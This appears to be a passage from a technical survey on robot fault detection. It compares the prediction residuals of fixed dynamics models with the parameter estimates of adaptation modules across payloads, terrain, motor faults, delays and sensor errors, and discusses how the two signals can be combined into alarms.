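A payload is detectable even when the robot stands still, because gravity acts on it. If a 15 kg robot stands with 9 kg on its back, its legs push up with enough force to support 24 kg. A fixed predictor built for a 15 kg body therefore predicts an upward acceleration of 5.9 m/s² and a speed of 0.12 m/s after 0.02 s. The robot does not move, so the same residual recurs at every step, much like the steady force that Haddadin and colleagues reconstructed for their 2.4 kg load. A rope pulling down with 88 N would produce the same residual. The two can be distinguished only when the robot accelerates, because the payload adds inertia and the rope does not.

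Parameter estimates also change with load. Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation*, trained one controller for vehicles of very different sizes. Its adaptation module turns the last fifth of a second of motion into eight numbers. When the team attached 200 g to the outer end of a flying 985 g vehicle, several numbers jumped and settled at new averages, while two ended up close to their old ones. In an earlier version of the controller, described in *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters* (2022), every number changed with each added payload. A designer can't know in advance which numbers will change, so the alarm has to monitor all of them.

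The 200 g load was within the training range for payload mass but hung farther out than any payload in training, so a good range check should have raised an alarm. The published plot doesn't show whether one would have, because it doesn't compare the new values with those from training. All eight numbers also changed during takeoff, so an alarm that reacts to any sudden shift would sound on every flight.

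### Steady wind or pull

A steady wind also leaves a constant residual. A force of 6 N on a 1.3 kg multirotor produces 4.6 m/s² of unexplained acceleration, whether the vehicle hovers or flies a curve. In Marco and colleagues' Go1 trials, a rope had a similar effect on the walking robot's path.

Zhao, Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation*, tested the estimate in simulation with a 6 N wind, 36% stronger than any force in training. Their six-rotor vehicle flew a heart-shaped path that was windy on one side. The component of the latent estimate that they plotted changed with the wind and not with the turns of the path, as a useful alarm signal should. Training had included external forces of up to 2.6 N along each axis, so the wind was an out-of-range value of a familiar parameter. A module trained without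 external forces might respond differently.

The comparison also included a controller with a *disturbance observer*, a filter that infers the external force in newtons from the vehicle's motion. An engineer can compare this estimate directly with the 2.6 N limit. The controller strayed from the path by 12.5 cm on average, compared with 11.0 cm for the adaptive policy, so it was only slightly less accurate here, but it required much more computation.

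Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues measured how well real quadcopters followed commands under three disturbances. They compared their adaptive controller with one that calculates motor speeds from an accurate model of the healthy vehicle. The table gives typical errors for the smaller, 267 g quadcopter.

| Condition | Rotation-rate error, fixed model (rad/s) | Rotation-rate error, adaptive (rad/s) | Position error, adaptive (cm) |
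|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed circle | 0.34 | 0.72 | 3.3 |
| Circle in wind of up to 3.5 m/s | 1.37 | 0.43 | 13.0 |
| Circle with a 30 g load under one motor | 1.36 | 0.51 | 13.0 |
| Hover with 20% less thrust from one motor | 1.41 | 0.58 | 32.5 |

These errors are differences between commanded and actual motion, not prediction residuals. Still, the fixed model's errors rose about fourfold, which suggests that its predictions would have been wrong too. The adaptive controller's rotation-rate error was lower under all three disturbances than in undisturbed flight, so an alarm based on that error would have missed them. Its position error did rise, probably because the outer position controller does not adapt. Each figure comes from only three flights.

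### An unseen disturbance on a legged robot

In *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) recorded the prediction error of a fixed predictor on a simulated quadruped. They had trained the predictor in a simulation with fixed physics and no disturbances. It outputs an expected next observation and a standard deviation. After 200 steps, they applied a disturbance to the robot's body. The paper reports a strong correlation between the prediction error and the predicted standard deviation, but gives no coefficient and doesn't specify the disturbance.

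A single jump could produce a strong correlation. If both quantities rise at step 200, they correlate over the whole run even if they are unrelated within each half. The predictor also calculates the standard deviation from the current observation and command alone, so the standard deviation can respond to a disturbance that pushes the robot into an unusual posture, but not to a change in physics that leaves the posture ordinary.

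The correlation can even weaken an alarm, because the usual score divides the squared error by the predicted variance. A monitor should therefore also track the raw error.

### Incline

On a 5° slope, gravity pulls a 15 kg robot downhill with 12.8 N. A rope pulling backwards with the same force on flat ground would require nearly the same effort from the legs. The robot can tell the two apart because it measures the direction of gravity relative to its body. If it walks with its body parallel to the slope, the measured direction is 5° off its usual value, while its legs keep their usual lengths.

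A physics-based predictor that uses this measurement accounts for most of the 12.8 N, so its residual stays small. A learned predictor trained on flat ground has had few examples of that combination of tilt and leg posture, so its error may come from the unfamiliar state rather than from changed physics. If the body stays level, a foot placed 20 cm ahead meets the slope 1.7 cm higher than expected, which causes a residual at the footfall. An adaptation module without a slope parameter can only represent the incline through other parameters. Even so, GRAM's estimates disagreed more at some steps in the tests that included slopes.

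### Slippery ground

A foot does not slip as long as the sideways force $F_T$ stays below $\mu F_N$, where $F_N$ is the force pressing the foot down and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If a gait never needs more than $F_T = 0.25\,F_N$, floors with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.8 produce the same motion, so neither signal can distinguish them until the robot turns or brakes harder. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.1, the foot slides, and a fixed predictor that assumed good grip immediately produces a residual.

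A friction estimate can stay wrong even while the foot is slipping. *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts $\mu$ to reduce the residual of a physics model. If the current estimate is too high, the foot in the model sticks while the real foot slides. The modelled foot still sticks at a slightly lower $\mu$, so the residual doesn't change and doesn't indicate that the estimate should be lower. The estimated friction can therefore look normal even though the residual is large.

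Their remedy changes the condition for sliding. In the exact model, the foot's sliding speed multiplied by the unused friction, $\mu^2F_N^2 - F_T^2$, must equal zero, so either the foot is still or friction is at its limit. When calculating how to adjust $\mu$, they set the product to a small positive number instead. In that calculation, the foot always slides slightly, by an amount that depends on $\mu$, so the estimate can start to fall. An adaptation module doesn't have this particular problem because it doesn't search for $\mu$ during operation. RMA's estimate did shift once the A1's feet slipped on oil.

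Small slips are hard to detect with ordinary sensors. *SlipSense* (Liu, Cheah and Chuah, 2026) fitted a real Go1 with a foot sensor that measures pressure, acceleration and rotation. An autoencoder was trained on steps with firm footing, and an unusually high reconstruction error raised an alarm. The study compared this with a standard method that calculates the foot's speed from the joint sensors and the body's motion. The robot trotted between a normal floor and a vinyl sheet sprayed with lubricant while motion capture recorded how far the foot slid.

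Over more than 200 steps, the foot sensor classified 85.9% correctly and the standard method 69.3%. The 30 smallest slips that the foot sensor detected averaged 24 mm, compared with 81 mm for the standard method. These averages are favourable to both methods because they leave out missed slips. A residual alarm without a foot sensor uses much the same measurements as the standard method, so it may also miss slips of a few centimetres.

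Slipping can also corrupt the speed estimate that the predictor takes as input. Many legged robots infer their speed by assuming that a planted foot stays still, so a foot sliding at 0.3 m/s can add an error of that size. Learned estimators can reduce this error. In *TRACE* (2026), a learned estimator had lower position and orientation errors than the alternatives on a powdered whiteboard, and on an air mat that its simulated training had not covered. The size of the residual on a given floor may therefore depend on the speed estimator.

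### Soft ground

When a robot stands still on foam and all its feet sink equally, the joint loads, joint angles and gravity direction are the same as on concrete. Neither signal can detect the foam, because ordinary on-board sensors don't measure the body's height.

The difference appears when the robot steps. If the foam gives way by 1 cm for every 40 N, the force under a landing foot builds up more slowly than on concrete and fades more slowly at push-off. A fixed predictor trained on hard floors should have residuals at these moments. The adaptation module's estimates may shift toward extra mass or weaker motors in response, as in the earlier foam example. The better those parameters reproduce the foam's effect, the less of it remains in an adaptive predictor's residual.

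### Impact

A push of 100 N for 10 milliseconds changes a 15 kg robot's speed by 0.07 m/s. A fixed predictor's residual is large for a step or two, then returns to normal unless the push has left the robot in an unfamiliar posture. Haddadin and colleagues measured such short residuals in their collision tests.

An impact stays in the adaptation module's input for as long as the history lasts. In RMA, that would be half a second, during which the estimate might shift even though mass and friction haven't changed. A payload keeps the estimate at a new value, so waiting slightly longer than the history distinguishes a payload from an impact, but that delay makes the estimate a poor collision alarm.

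### Weakened motors

A motor with health $h$, where 1 means full strength, delivers $h\,a$ when the policy commands torque $a$. A fixed predictor expects $a$, so it is wrong by

$$(1-h)\,a$$

An actuator at 70% health falls 3 newton-metres short of a commanded 10, but has no shortfall when the command is zero. In De Luca's power-loss experiment, such a fault showed in the residual when the actuator was only 10% weaker than normal.

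Most walking robots command joint angles instead, and a controller turns the gap between the target and actual angles into torque. Suppose the controller produces 40 newton-metres per radian and a knee needs 4 newton-metres to support its load. With a healthy motor, the knee sags 0.10 radians below its target. With a motor at 70% strength, it sags 0.14 radians. A weak motor is therefore detectable while the robot is standing, provided that joint carries weight.

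Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, trained a network to estimate each joint's health from the last ten steps. They plotted true and estimated health for three of the five weakened joints on one simulated Go2. They report no estimation errors over many runs, but the estimates seem useful for control. A policy that received them earned a return of 36.1 on flat ground, compared with 18.2 for a policy trained on the same faults without them.

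The Go2 simulation weakens a joint by moving its target angle closer to the default pose, but leaves the controller at full strength. A joint commanded to its default pose therefore shows no fault, however much weight it carries. On a real robot, a joint with a weak motor would sag under that weight. An estimator trained in this simulation might miss the sag or attribute it to another cause.

A hovering quadcopter uses all its motors constantly, so a weak one can be detected without a special manoeuvre. In the 20% thrust-loss test, the affected motor needs a command 25% above normal to keep the vehicle level. On the 985 g quadcopter, a 62 g weight directly below the motor would require the same increase. In hover, the two cases differ mainly by a small torque about the vertical axis. A motor lifting a real weight produces more thrust, and so more reaction torque from its propeller, while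 the weakened motor produces only its normal thrust.

The two signals can also respond very differently to the same fault, such as the thrust loss. Training had multiplied each motor's speed by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. Thrust grows with the square of speed, so 80% thrust corresponds to 89% speed, which is well within the training range and should not trigger a range check. Yet the controller with the fixed model could not keep the 985 g quadcopter in the air without human intervention, so a fixed predictor would probably have had a large residual.

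### Overheated and seized motors

An overheated motor may follow ordinary commands perfectly and fail only at high torque. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) models degradation on a simulated Go1 in this way, by multiplying each motor's maximum torque by a factor $\rho$. The missing torque is

$$\max(0,\; |\tau| - \rho\,\tau_{max})$$

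where $\tau$ is the torque that the controller requests. Suppose a healthy motor can deliver 20 newton-metres and overheating reduces this to 15. If walking never needs more than 12, the fault causes no residual and leaves no evidence in the history for an estimator to use. An hour of walking establishes only that the motor can still deliver 12. A jump that needs 18 exposes the fault by falling 3 newton-metres short, perhaps too late to prevent a fall.

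To predict the healthy limit, the predictor also needs training data that reaches it. *KlaskTron* (2026), which presents a robot platform for adversarial games, trains a motor model on 12.5 minutes of real motion. Because the recordings included commanded speeds of up to 0.7 m/s, the model learned where the motors could no longer deliver the commanded acceleration. Slower recordings might not have contained those limits.

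A seized joint stays at one angle whatever the command. A fixed predictor has a residual whenever it predicts that the joint will move, but none while the policy commands it to stay still. Mittag and colleagues reported that ACTI detected a stuck actuator, among other faults, in simulation. The response of an adaptation estimate is harder to predict. In the Go2 model of Zhang, Wang and Zuo, a joint with zero health returns to its default pose, whereas a real gearbox can seize at any angle, so their network might not assign zero health to a seized joint.

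### Command delay

Let $B\,a_t$ be the contribution of the current command to the next state. If commands arrive $d$ steps late, the robot executes $a_{t-d}$ while a fixed predictor assumes $a_t$. The residual is

$$r_t = -B\,(a_t - a_{t-d})$$

The residual from a command delay is proportional to the change in command over the delay, so it is zero when the command is constant. If the delay is a fraction $\lambda$ of one step, the old command remains active for that fraction and the residual is roughly $-\lambda B(a_t - a_{t-1})$.

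*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) uses a delay of 5 milliseconds to simulate the communication lag of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. At 50 steps a second, that is a quarter of a step. If a knee's target swings 0.3 radians to either side twice a second, it changes by up to 0.075 radians per step, so the delay has the same effect as a command error of up to 0.019 radians. The error changes sign with the direction of the swing, so averaging over a stride cancels it. If each residual is first multiplied by the change in command, the delay gives the product the same sign in both directions, and averaging no longer cancels the effect.

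The estimate can absorb a delay when the motion is regular. The earlier 10 kg cart, with a damping of 2 and a training range of 0 to 4, shows how. If its force follows a sine wave with angular frequency $\omega$ and arrives $d$ seconds late, a mass and a damping fit the motion exactly. The mass barely changes, and the damping is approximately

$$b' \approx b - m\,\omega^2 d$$

With a delay of 20 milliseconds and one swing every four seconds, the fitted damping is 1.5 and neither alarm is triggered. With the same delay and one swing per second, the fitted damping is −5.9, far outside the training range of 0 to 4. A network trained on that range would probably estimate a damping near 0 instead, leaving a residual. If the same history contains both swing rates, no single damping value fits, and least squares also leaves a residual.

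Neither signal shows where the delay occurs. According to the Spot paper, delaying the action by the total amount is equivalent to splitting the delay between observations and actions. A predictor can learn the normal delay from past commands. The motor model in *KlaskTron* does this with ten steps of history, so only a later change in the delay would raise its residual.

*Homeward* (2026) shows in simulated tests of robot arms that the effect of a delay depends heavily on whether the robot moves during it. When policies acted on observations a quarter of a second old, unmodified policies lost 15 to 48 points and those using the paper's method lost 38 to 70. When the robot instead held its pose for a quarter of a second while waiting for each new command, scores for the paper's method changed by only −3.7 to +1.2 points. These scores measure task performance, not residuals.

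### Joint-sensor offset

If an angle sensor reads $q + c$ instead of $q$, the constant $c$ cancels in the difference between one reading and the next. Let $g(q)$ be the change in angle that the dynamics produce at angle $q$. The predictor calculates $g(q+c)$, so the residual is

$$g(q) - g(q+c) \approx -c\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial q}$$

The offset therefore remains visible only to the extent that the dynamics depend on the joint angle.

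If the angle reading of a freely hanging link that swings like a 30 cm pendulum is offset by 0.1 radians, the predicted acceleration near the vertical is wrong by 3.3 rad/s². Over 0.02 seconds, this changes the predicted speed by 0.065 rad/s and the predicted angle by about 0.00065 radians, a small fraction of the offset. These errors almost disappear when the link is horizontal, because gravity's torque hardly changes with small changes in angle there. The motor controller adds nothing to the residual, since it uses the same wrong reading as the predictor. If the offset appears suddenly, the reading jumps by 0.1 radians, but only in one time step.

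A parameter estimate can account for the rest. For the last link in a chain, a wrong joint angle has the same effect as a centre of mass shifted slightly to one side. If the centre of mass is 10 cm from the joint, an offset of 0.1 radians is equivalent to a sideways shift of 1 cm. This equivalence no longer holds during contact, because the same offset puts the foot of a 20 cm shank 2 cm from its calculated position. The Go2's training did include joint biases of up to 0.1 radians, so its module could have learned their effects.

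### Gear backlash and flexibility

Backlash, the gap between gear teeth, delays a joint when its motor reverses. If the gap is 0.02 radians and the motor turns at 2 rad/s, the joint follows 10 milliseconds late, or half a step at 50 Hz. A fixed predictor with a sensor on the joint side has a brief residual after each reversal. When a robot stands, its weight loads the knees in one direction and keeps the teeth pressed together, so the gap has no effect.

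A module trained with varying delays may mistake backlash for a delay, since the joint starts late in both cases. Steady acceleration in one direction can distinguish them, because a command delay shifts the whole movement while backlash has no further effect once the gear teeth touch.

A flexible gear twists under load. With a stiffness of 500 newton-metres per radian, a torque of 10 newton-metres twists it by 0.02 radians. If the sensor is on the motor side, it doesn't measure this twist, so the error resembles a joint-sensor offset that grows with the load. The error is small and constant under a constant load, but a rapidly changing load can make the leg vibrate, which may be visible in the body's measured rotation.

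### Reordered observations and other software faults

If a software update swaps the readings of two knees, the predictor compares the movement of one knee with the command sent to the other. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, so swapping their knee readings changes little. But the two front legs move in opposition. If their knees move 0.05 radians per step in opposite directions, swapping the readings produces residuals of 0.10 radians.

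A repeated data packet produces two residuals of opposite sign. If a joint moves by 0.05 radians per step and the sensor message repeats once, the residual is −0.05 radians on that step and +0.05 on the next. These cancel in a plain average, but squaring them first makes the fault detectable.

No setting of mass or friction corresponds to swapped sensor readings, so an adaptation module's estimate could take any value, including an ordinary one. The policy also receives the swapped readings, and the robot may fall within a few steps, so the monitor can't average over a long window to detect this kind of fault. If the swap was already present when engineers trained the predictor on the robot's data, it causes no residual.

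### Slow wear

Suppose joint friction rises by 20% over a year. A monitor that keeps its original baseline can eventually measure the full 20% increase. If engineers recalibrate it every week, each new baseline includes the wear so far, and the monitor can measure an increase of at most about 0.4%. The largest visible change is the rate of wear multiplied by the time between resets. Recalibrating in smaller steps or using a slowly moving average doesn't help, because both also follow the wear.

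The training range doesn't change, so checking the adaptation estimate against fixed limits can still detect accumulated wear if the adaptation module represents it. A residual alarm can also detect this wear if it keeps its first baseline for comparison.

### Effects side by side

In the table, "measured" means an experiment recorded the signal, or a close substitute, while that effect was present. The other entries follow from the derivations and examples above.

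| Effect | Residual of a fixed predictor | Parameter estimate | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added load | steady (measured) | lasting shift (measured) | always, even at rest |
| Steady wind or pull | steady (measured) | lasting shift if training included forces (measured in simulation) | throughout the wind or pull |
| Incline | small if the model uses the gravity direction (inferred) | may resemble other parameters (inferred) | mainly at footfalls |
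| Slippery ground | rises during a slip (measured with a foot sensor) | shifts once feet slide (measured) | only when a foot slides |
| Soft ground | rises at touchdown and push-off (inferred) | may resemble extra mass or weak motors (inferred) | when stepping, not standing |
| Impact | short spike (measured) | temporary shift at most (inferred) | during and just after contact |
| Weakened motor | grows with the motor's effort (measured) | lower strength if training included it (measured in simulation) | when the motor works |
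| Overheated motor | none below the reduced torque limit (inferred) | no shift below that limit (inferred) | near peak torque |
| Seized motor | rises when the joint should move (measured in simulation) | uncertain (inferred) | when the policy tries to move the joint |
| Command delay | proportional to the change in command (inferred) | may resemble lower damping (inferred) | when commands change |
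| Joint-sensor offset | one jump, then small (inferred) | may resemble a shifted centre of mass (inferred) | where dynamics depend on the angle, and in contact |
| Gear backlash | short spikes (inferred) | may resemble a delay (inferred) | after reversals |
| Gear flexibility | small under constant load (inferred) | may resemble a joint offset (inferred) | when the load changes |
| Reordered observations | large if the swapped joints move differently (inferred) | unpredictable (inferred) | when those joints move |
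| Slow wear | grows only against a fixed baseline (inferred) | drifts if the module represents the wear (inferred) | over weeks or months |

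## How can the two signals be combined?

The first step in combining the signals is choosing the predictor. If a Go2 trained with loads of up to 3 kg picks up 2 kg, a fixed predictor for the unloaded robot keeps the residual alarm on until the robot puts the load down. An adaptive predictor avoids this false alarm, but the alarm would also stay off if the estimate had shifted to account for a failing motor, as happened with the cart.

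A monitor can run both predictors with one network. If $f(s,a,z)$ takes a parameter estimate as input, the monitor evaluates it once with the current estimate $\hat z$ and once with a reference $z_0$ recorded when the robot was healthy:

$$r_{\text{fix}} = s' - f(s,a,z_0), \qquad r_{\text{ad}} = s' - f(s,a,\hat z)$$

The difference, $r_{\text{fix}} - r_{\text{ad}} = f(s,a,\hat z) - f(s,a,z_0)$, is the part of the motion that the shift in the estimate accounts for. This part is the whole fixed residual for the 2 kg load and might be half of it on foam. If both residuals are small, nothing has changed that affects the current motion.

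### Both signals on a real crane

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) tested the two signals together as an alarm on a robotic crane. The simulator randomized the payload mass and the inertia and top speed of three motors. An estimator turns the last three seconds of motion into a latent estimate, and a second network uses this to predict the next state. One score measures how far the latent estimate lies from its values in ten normal runs, and the other does the same for the prediction error. The alarm sounds when either score crosses its own threshold.

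To calculate the prediction error, the network uses the latent estimate from normal operation instead of the current one, so the error responds to changed parameters as well as unmodeled effects. The network isn't completely fixed, though, because it also takes the recent history as input and may infer part of the change from that.

Human operators drove the crane through 240 runs. In 80 runs nothing was wrong, in 40 something struck the payload or its cable, and in 120 one motor ran at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. Training had covered motor speeds from 50% to 150% of normal. The table gives the average precision, which summarizes the share of correct alarms as the thresholds vary and is 0.17 for random scores.

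| Method | What it monitors | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | prediction error | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| ROA | latent estimate from a control policy | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| RWM | prediction error and estimated parameters | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| AWARE | prediction error and latent estimate | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Adding the latent estimate to a transformer's prediction error helped moderately with precise measurements and much more with noisy cameras. Noise enters the prediction error directly, while the estimator uses a whole history and was trained on simulated sensor noise.

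The latent estimate mostly detected motors weakened to 75% and 50%. It was less effective for the larger faults, at 25% and 0%, which fits the earlier argument that estimates become unreliable outside the training range. The prediction error detected the fault in more runs as the fault grew, and it was far better than the latent estimate at detecting collisions. Once the latent estimate had settled, about four seconds after the fault, a decoder used it to identify the weakened motor in 88% of cases with cameras and 93% with motion capture.

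The crane test treats every departure from the reference runs as abnormal, even a motor at 75%, which training covered, so it doesn't show whether the combination can separate harmless changes from faults. Beddow and colleagues warn that a new but harmless operating condition may cause false alarms. Using two thresholds can also increase false alarms. If each score alone raises a false alarm in 1% of normal runs, the two together raise one in up to 2%.

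*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) combines forecasting error, reconstruction error, and the spread of repeated predictions made with random network units disabled. The combination outperformed forecasting error alone, with an AUROC of up to 0.98 on a ship and 0.96 on a mobile robot. It doesn't include an adaptation module's estimate.

### What each combination suggests

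The table below uses the adaptive residual and an explicit estimate. The estimator must have trained on a wider range than the policy, so that its estimates can fall outside the policy's training range.

| Adaptive residual | Estimate | What it suggests | What it can't rule out | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | inside | familiar dynamics | an absorbed fault, or one that the current motion doesn't expose | continue and log the estimate |
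| small | outside | a familiar parameter beyond its limit | an unmodeled effect that imitates the parameter, or too little excitation | reduce speed or load and check the named cause |
| large | inside | an unmodeled effect | an out-of-range parameter that the estimate missed, an unfamiliar posture, a sensor fault | slow down, repeat the motion, and stop if the residual persists |
| large | outside | a large change, or several at once | a sensor fault that corrupts both signals | stop, and don't rely on the estimate as a diagnosis |

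If the estimator was trained only on the policy's range, its estimate can't rise above 3 kg even when the load is 9 kg, so the load may look like an unmodeled effect.

The two signals also take time to settle. Right after a robot picks up a load, most of the history still comes from the unloaded robot, so the adaptive residual is large while the estimate is still inside the training range. The monitor should wait slightly longer than the time the history covers before reading the table. If the residual is large enough to indicate a risk of falling, the monitor should trigger a stop without waiting.

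Adding the fixed residual helps when the adaptive residual is small and the estimate is inside the range. If the fixed residual is small, the robot still moves as it did when it was healthy. A large one means something has changed that the parameters can account for. The monitor can't distinguish a box on the robot's back from a fault that the adaptation has absorbed, but an operator who knows nobody has loaded the robot can rule out the box.

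### Keeping a frozen reference

If a dynamics model keeps learning during deployment, the conditions that trigger an alarm based on its prediction errors gradually change. *Beyond Domain Randomization* updated a legged robot's dynamics model with about 30 minutes of real data and retrained the policy in the updated model. The robot then walked with a 15 kg payload in four of five trials, while the original policy failed in all five. But a prediction-error alarm based on the updated model would no longer flag that payload.

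Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, keep one part of their quadrotor model frozen:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = f_{\text{prior}}(s_t,a_t) + D(s_t,a_t,z_t)$$

Here $f_{\text{prior}}$ is rigid-body physics and stays fixed. The network $D$ learns a correction from real flights, and $z_t$ is a latent estimate from recent motion. After a propeller was cut, the tracking error on a figure-eight path fell from 52 cm to 24 cm in two rounds of learning, and later to 12 cm. The full model's residual probably shrank too, although the propeller was still damaged. A monitor that logged the size of the correction $D$ would still have a record of the damage.

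The same method can treat sensor errors as real dynamics. The flights used precise motion capture, and Xing and colleagues warn that with on-board sensors the model could learn noise in this way. Suppose a hovering quadrotor's speed estimate reads 0.1 m/s too high. The physics model predicts 2 mm of movement in each 0.02-second step, but the vehicle stays where it is. The network then learns a correction of −2 mm per step for an effect that doesn't exist, and the policy is trained to compensate for it. A constant error like this doesn't average out over many flights, as random noise partly does.

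In *OCCAM* (Sanghvi, Folk and Taylor, 2024), the frozen reference could be the starting weights of a network's last layer. The network encodes recent history and predicts measures of performance, such as tracking error, a few seconds ahead. A Kalman filter then adjusts the last layer's weights to reduce the observed prediction errors. Sanghvi and colleagues tested this on simulated machines with parameters outside the training range, where they expected the history encoding alone to be inaccurate. Adjusting the weights worked better than relying only on the history. The distance of the weights from their starting values could therefore indicate a change that the history encoding has missed, though the paper does not test it as an alarm.

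The simplest frozen reference for an explicit estimate is a dated log. Suppose a robot walks the same route every morning, and the daily average of one motor's estimated strength varies by about 0.01. A straight line fitted to 60 days of averages gives the trend with a standard error of about 0.000075 per day. If the motor weakens by 0.0005 per day, the trend is more than six standard errors from zero, almost a year before the estimate reaches a training limit of 0.8. However, a seasonal change in temperature could produce a similar trend.

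A frozen reference model causes false alarms wherever it was inaccurate from the start. The monitor in *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) compares the rover's heading and speed with those of a reference model, and raises its alarm thresholds when the input signal changes quickly. This suppresses alarms from model errors during abrupt manoeuvres, but also makes the monitor less sensitive to faults that appear only during those manoeuvres.

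### Pausing updates while the residual is high

If an adaptive model stops learning while its residual is high, it can't adapt to a fault and hide it by lowering the residual. But it can't adapt to an ordinary payload either, so somebody has to confirm the payload before learning resumes. RMA's module doesn't change its weights during operation, so the monitor would instead hold its own copy of the module's estimate constant. The policy should still receive the current estimate, which it needs to keep the robot walking.

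Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a gradual version on a wheeled-legged robot with an arm. The walking policy stays fixed while a learner corrects a simple model of how the body moves. For each new prediction error, the learner calculates the probability $\rho$ that the error comes from a disturbance it shouldn't learn, and multiplies its update by roughly $1-\rho$. With a single error $e$, measured in normal standard deviations, and a well-trained learner, the formula is

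$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \frac12\log\kappa + \frac{e^2}{2}\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)$$

Here $p$ is the assumed share of disturbed steps and $\kappa$ is how many times larger the variance is during a disturbance. If $p$ is 0.1 and $\kappa$ is 25, errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 normal standard deviations give $\rho$ = 3%, 13%, 63% and 98%. The predicted error variance is larger in states where the learner has little data. If this uncertainty adds eight times the normal variance, an error of 4 normal standard deviations gives $\rho$ = 10%, so the learner still uses it.

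With these values, the rule slows absorption but doesn't always prevent it. Suppose that without the rule, the learner would correct 1% of its error at each step, at 50 steps per second. It would then reduce a lasting shift of four standard deviations to one standard deviation in about three seconds. The rule lengthens this to about seven seconds. With the rule, a shift of six takes about a minute and a half, and a shift of eight takes roughly eight hours. The learner keeps making progress because random noise sometimes makes the error look small enough to learn from.

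On the real robot, $\rho$ rose towards one during three pushes by hand and then returned to nearly zero. When the robot pushed open a 15 kg door, the prediction error rose to 0.12 but fell to about 0.025 by the end of the push, because the learner had adapted to the steady resistance. A controller should adapt in this way, but as an alarm, $\rho$ would probably detect a shove and miss a moderate, sustained pull.

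A high $\rho$ also makes the controller more cautious, much as a large spread does in GRAM. The controller relies less on predicted body motion and moves the arm towards a safe position while the walking policy restores the robot's balance.

### Predicting ahead with the estimated parameters

An estimate can fit the motion it came from and still fail on the next movement. A monitor can test for this by taking the estimate at one moment, using it with the recorded commands to predict the next second of motion, and comparing the prediction with what happened. If the estimate had absorbed dry friction, the prediction would be wrong when the cart changed speed. The result is available only after that second has passed.

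Zhang and colleagues score such predictions by comparing their squared error with that of the simple model without any learned correction. A score of 100% is perfect. A negative score means the correction makes the prediction worse, so zero would be a natural alarm threshold. In simulation, their learner scored 75% when predicting one second ahead, while an earlier method repeatedly fell below zero.

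Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, use forward prediction to choose safe commands. In simulation, their system SafeDPA trains an encoder that compresses the true physical settings into a vector $z$, together with a dynamics model:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,z) + g(x_t,z)\,a_t$$

It then trains the policy on the same vector and trains an adaptation module to estimate $z$ from recent motion. Finally, it adjusts the module and the dynamics model with a small amount of real data. RMA trains its encoder through the policy's reward, but Xiao and colleagues found in early experiments that the resulting vector didn't contain enough information for accurate predictions. The control-based latent estimate's low score on the crane is consistent with this finding. Training the encoder on prediction errors is probably better for an adaptive predictor.

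A *safety filter* checks each command before the robot executes it. It uses a function $h$, a weighted sum of state variables that is positive while the robot is safe. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's choice for which

$$h(\hat x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) + \epsilon$$

If the distance $h$ to a wall is currently 1 m, $\eta$ = 0.1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.05, the predicted distance after the next step must be at least 0.95 m. The margin $\epsilon$ allows for prediction errors.

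The safety proof assumes known limits on the errors in $f$, $g$ and the estimate of $z$ that hold for every state, command and environment. The margin must exceed the combined effect of these errors. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that exact limits are hard to establish and suggest estimating the margin from real data. Their formula for the margin adds the weights in $h$ without taking their absolute values, so positive and negative weights can cancel and make the margin too small.

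An unmodeled effect could break the assumption without warning, but a residual alarm could catch some such cases. If the measured distance to the wall is more than 5 cm below the prediction, the margin was too small, and the guarantee no longer holds. The safety argument would then set the threshold, instead of a chosen false-alarm rate. A smaller residual wouldn't prove that the margin is large enough, since the next command might cause a larger error.

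SafeDPA was tested on a real one-tenth-scale car, with and without the real-data adjustment, and compared with RMA trained with a collision penalty. The table gives the safety rates.

| System | Car alone | Dragging a box | Dragging a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| SafeDPA without real data | 34% | 70% | 45% |
| RMA with collision penalty | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The real data, about 17 minutes of driving in circles, made the model about ten times more accurate at predicting future states, which probably explains much of the improvement. SafeDPA had never encountered the box or the chair, but its simulator had varied a drag force, so these objects may have produced a familiar effect at new strengths. Its safety rate was lowest for the car alone, the only condition the real data covered, which suggests the percentages are rough.

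SafeDPA, OCCAM and the systems from Xing and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *Beyond Domain Randomization* were tested only as controllers. Their experiments measured outcomes such as tracking errors, rewards, crashes and safety rates, but not detection or false-alarm rates. The experiments on the crane and the digital twins did measure detection.

### Adding small test motions

Zhang and colleagues prove that their learner converges, assuming the data are *persistently exciting*, meaning that information about every learned parameter keeps growing as the robot moves. If a robot's work doesn't provide such data, the robot could add small motions, although no published study seems to have measured how much they improve an alarm on a walking robot.

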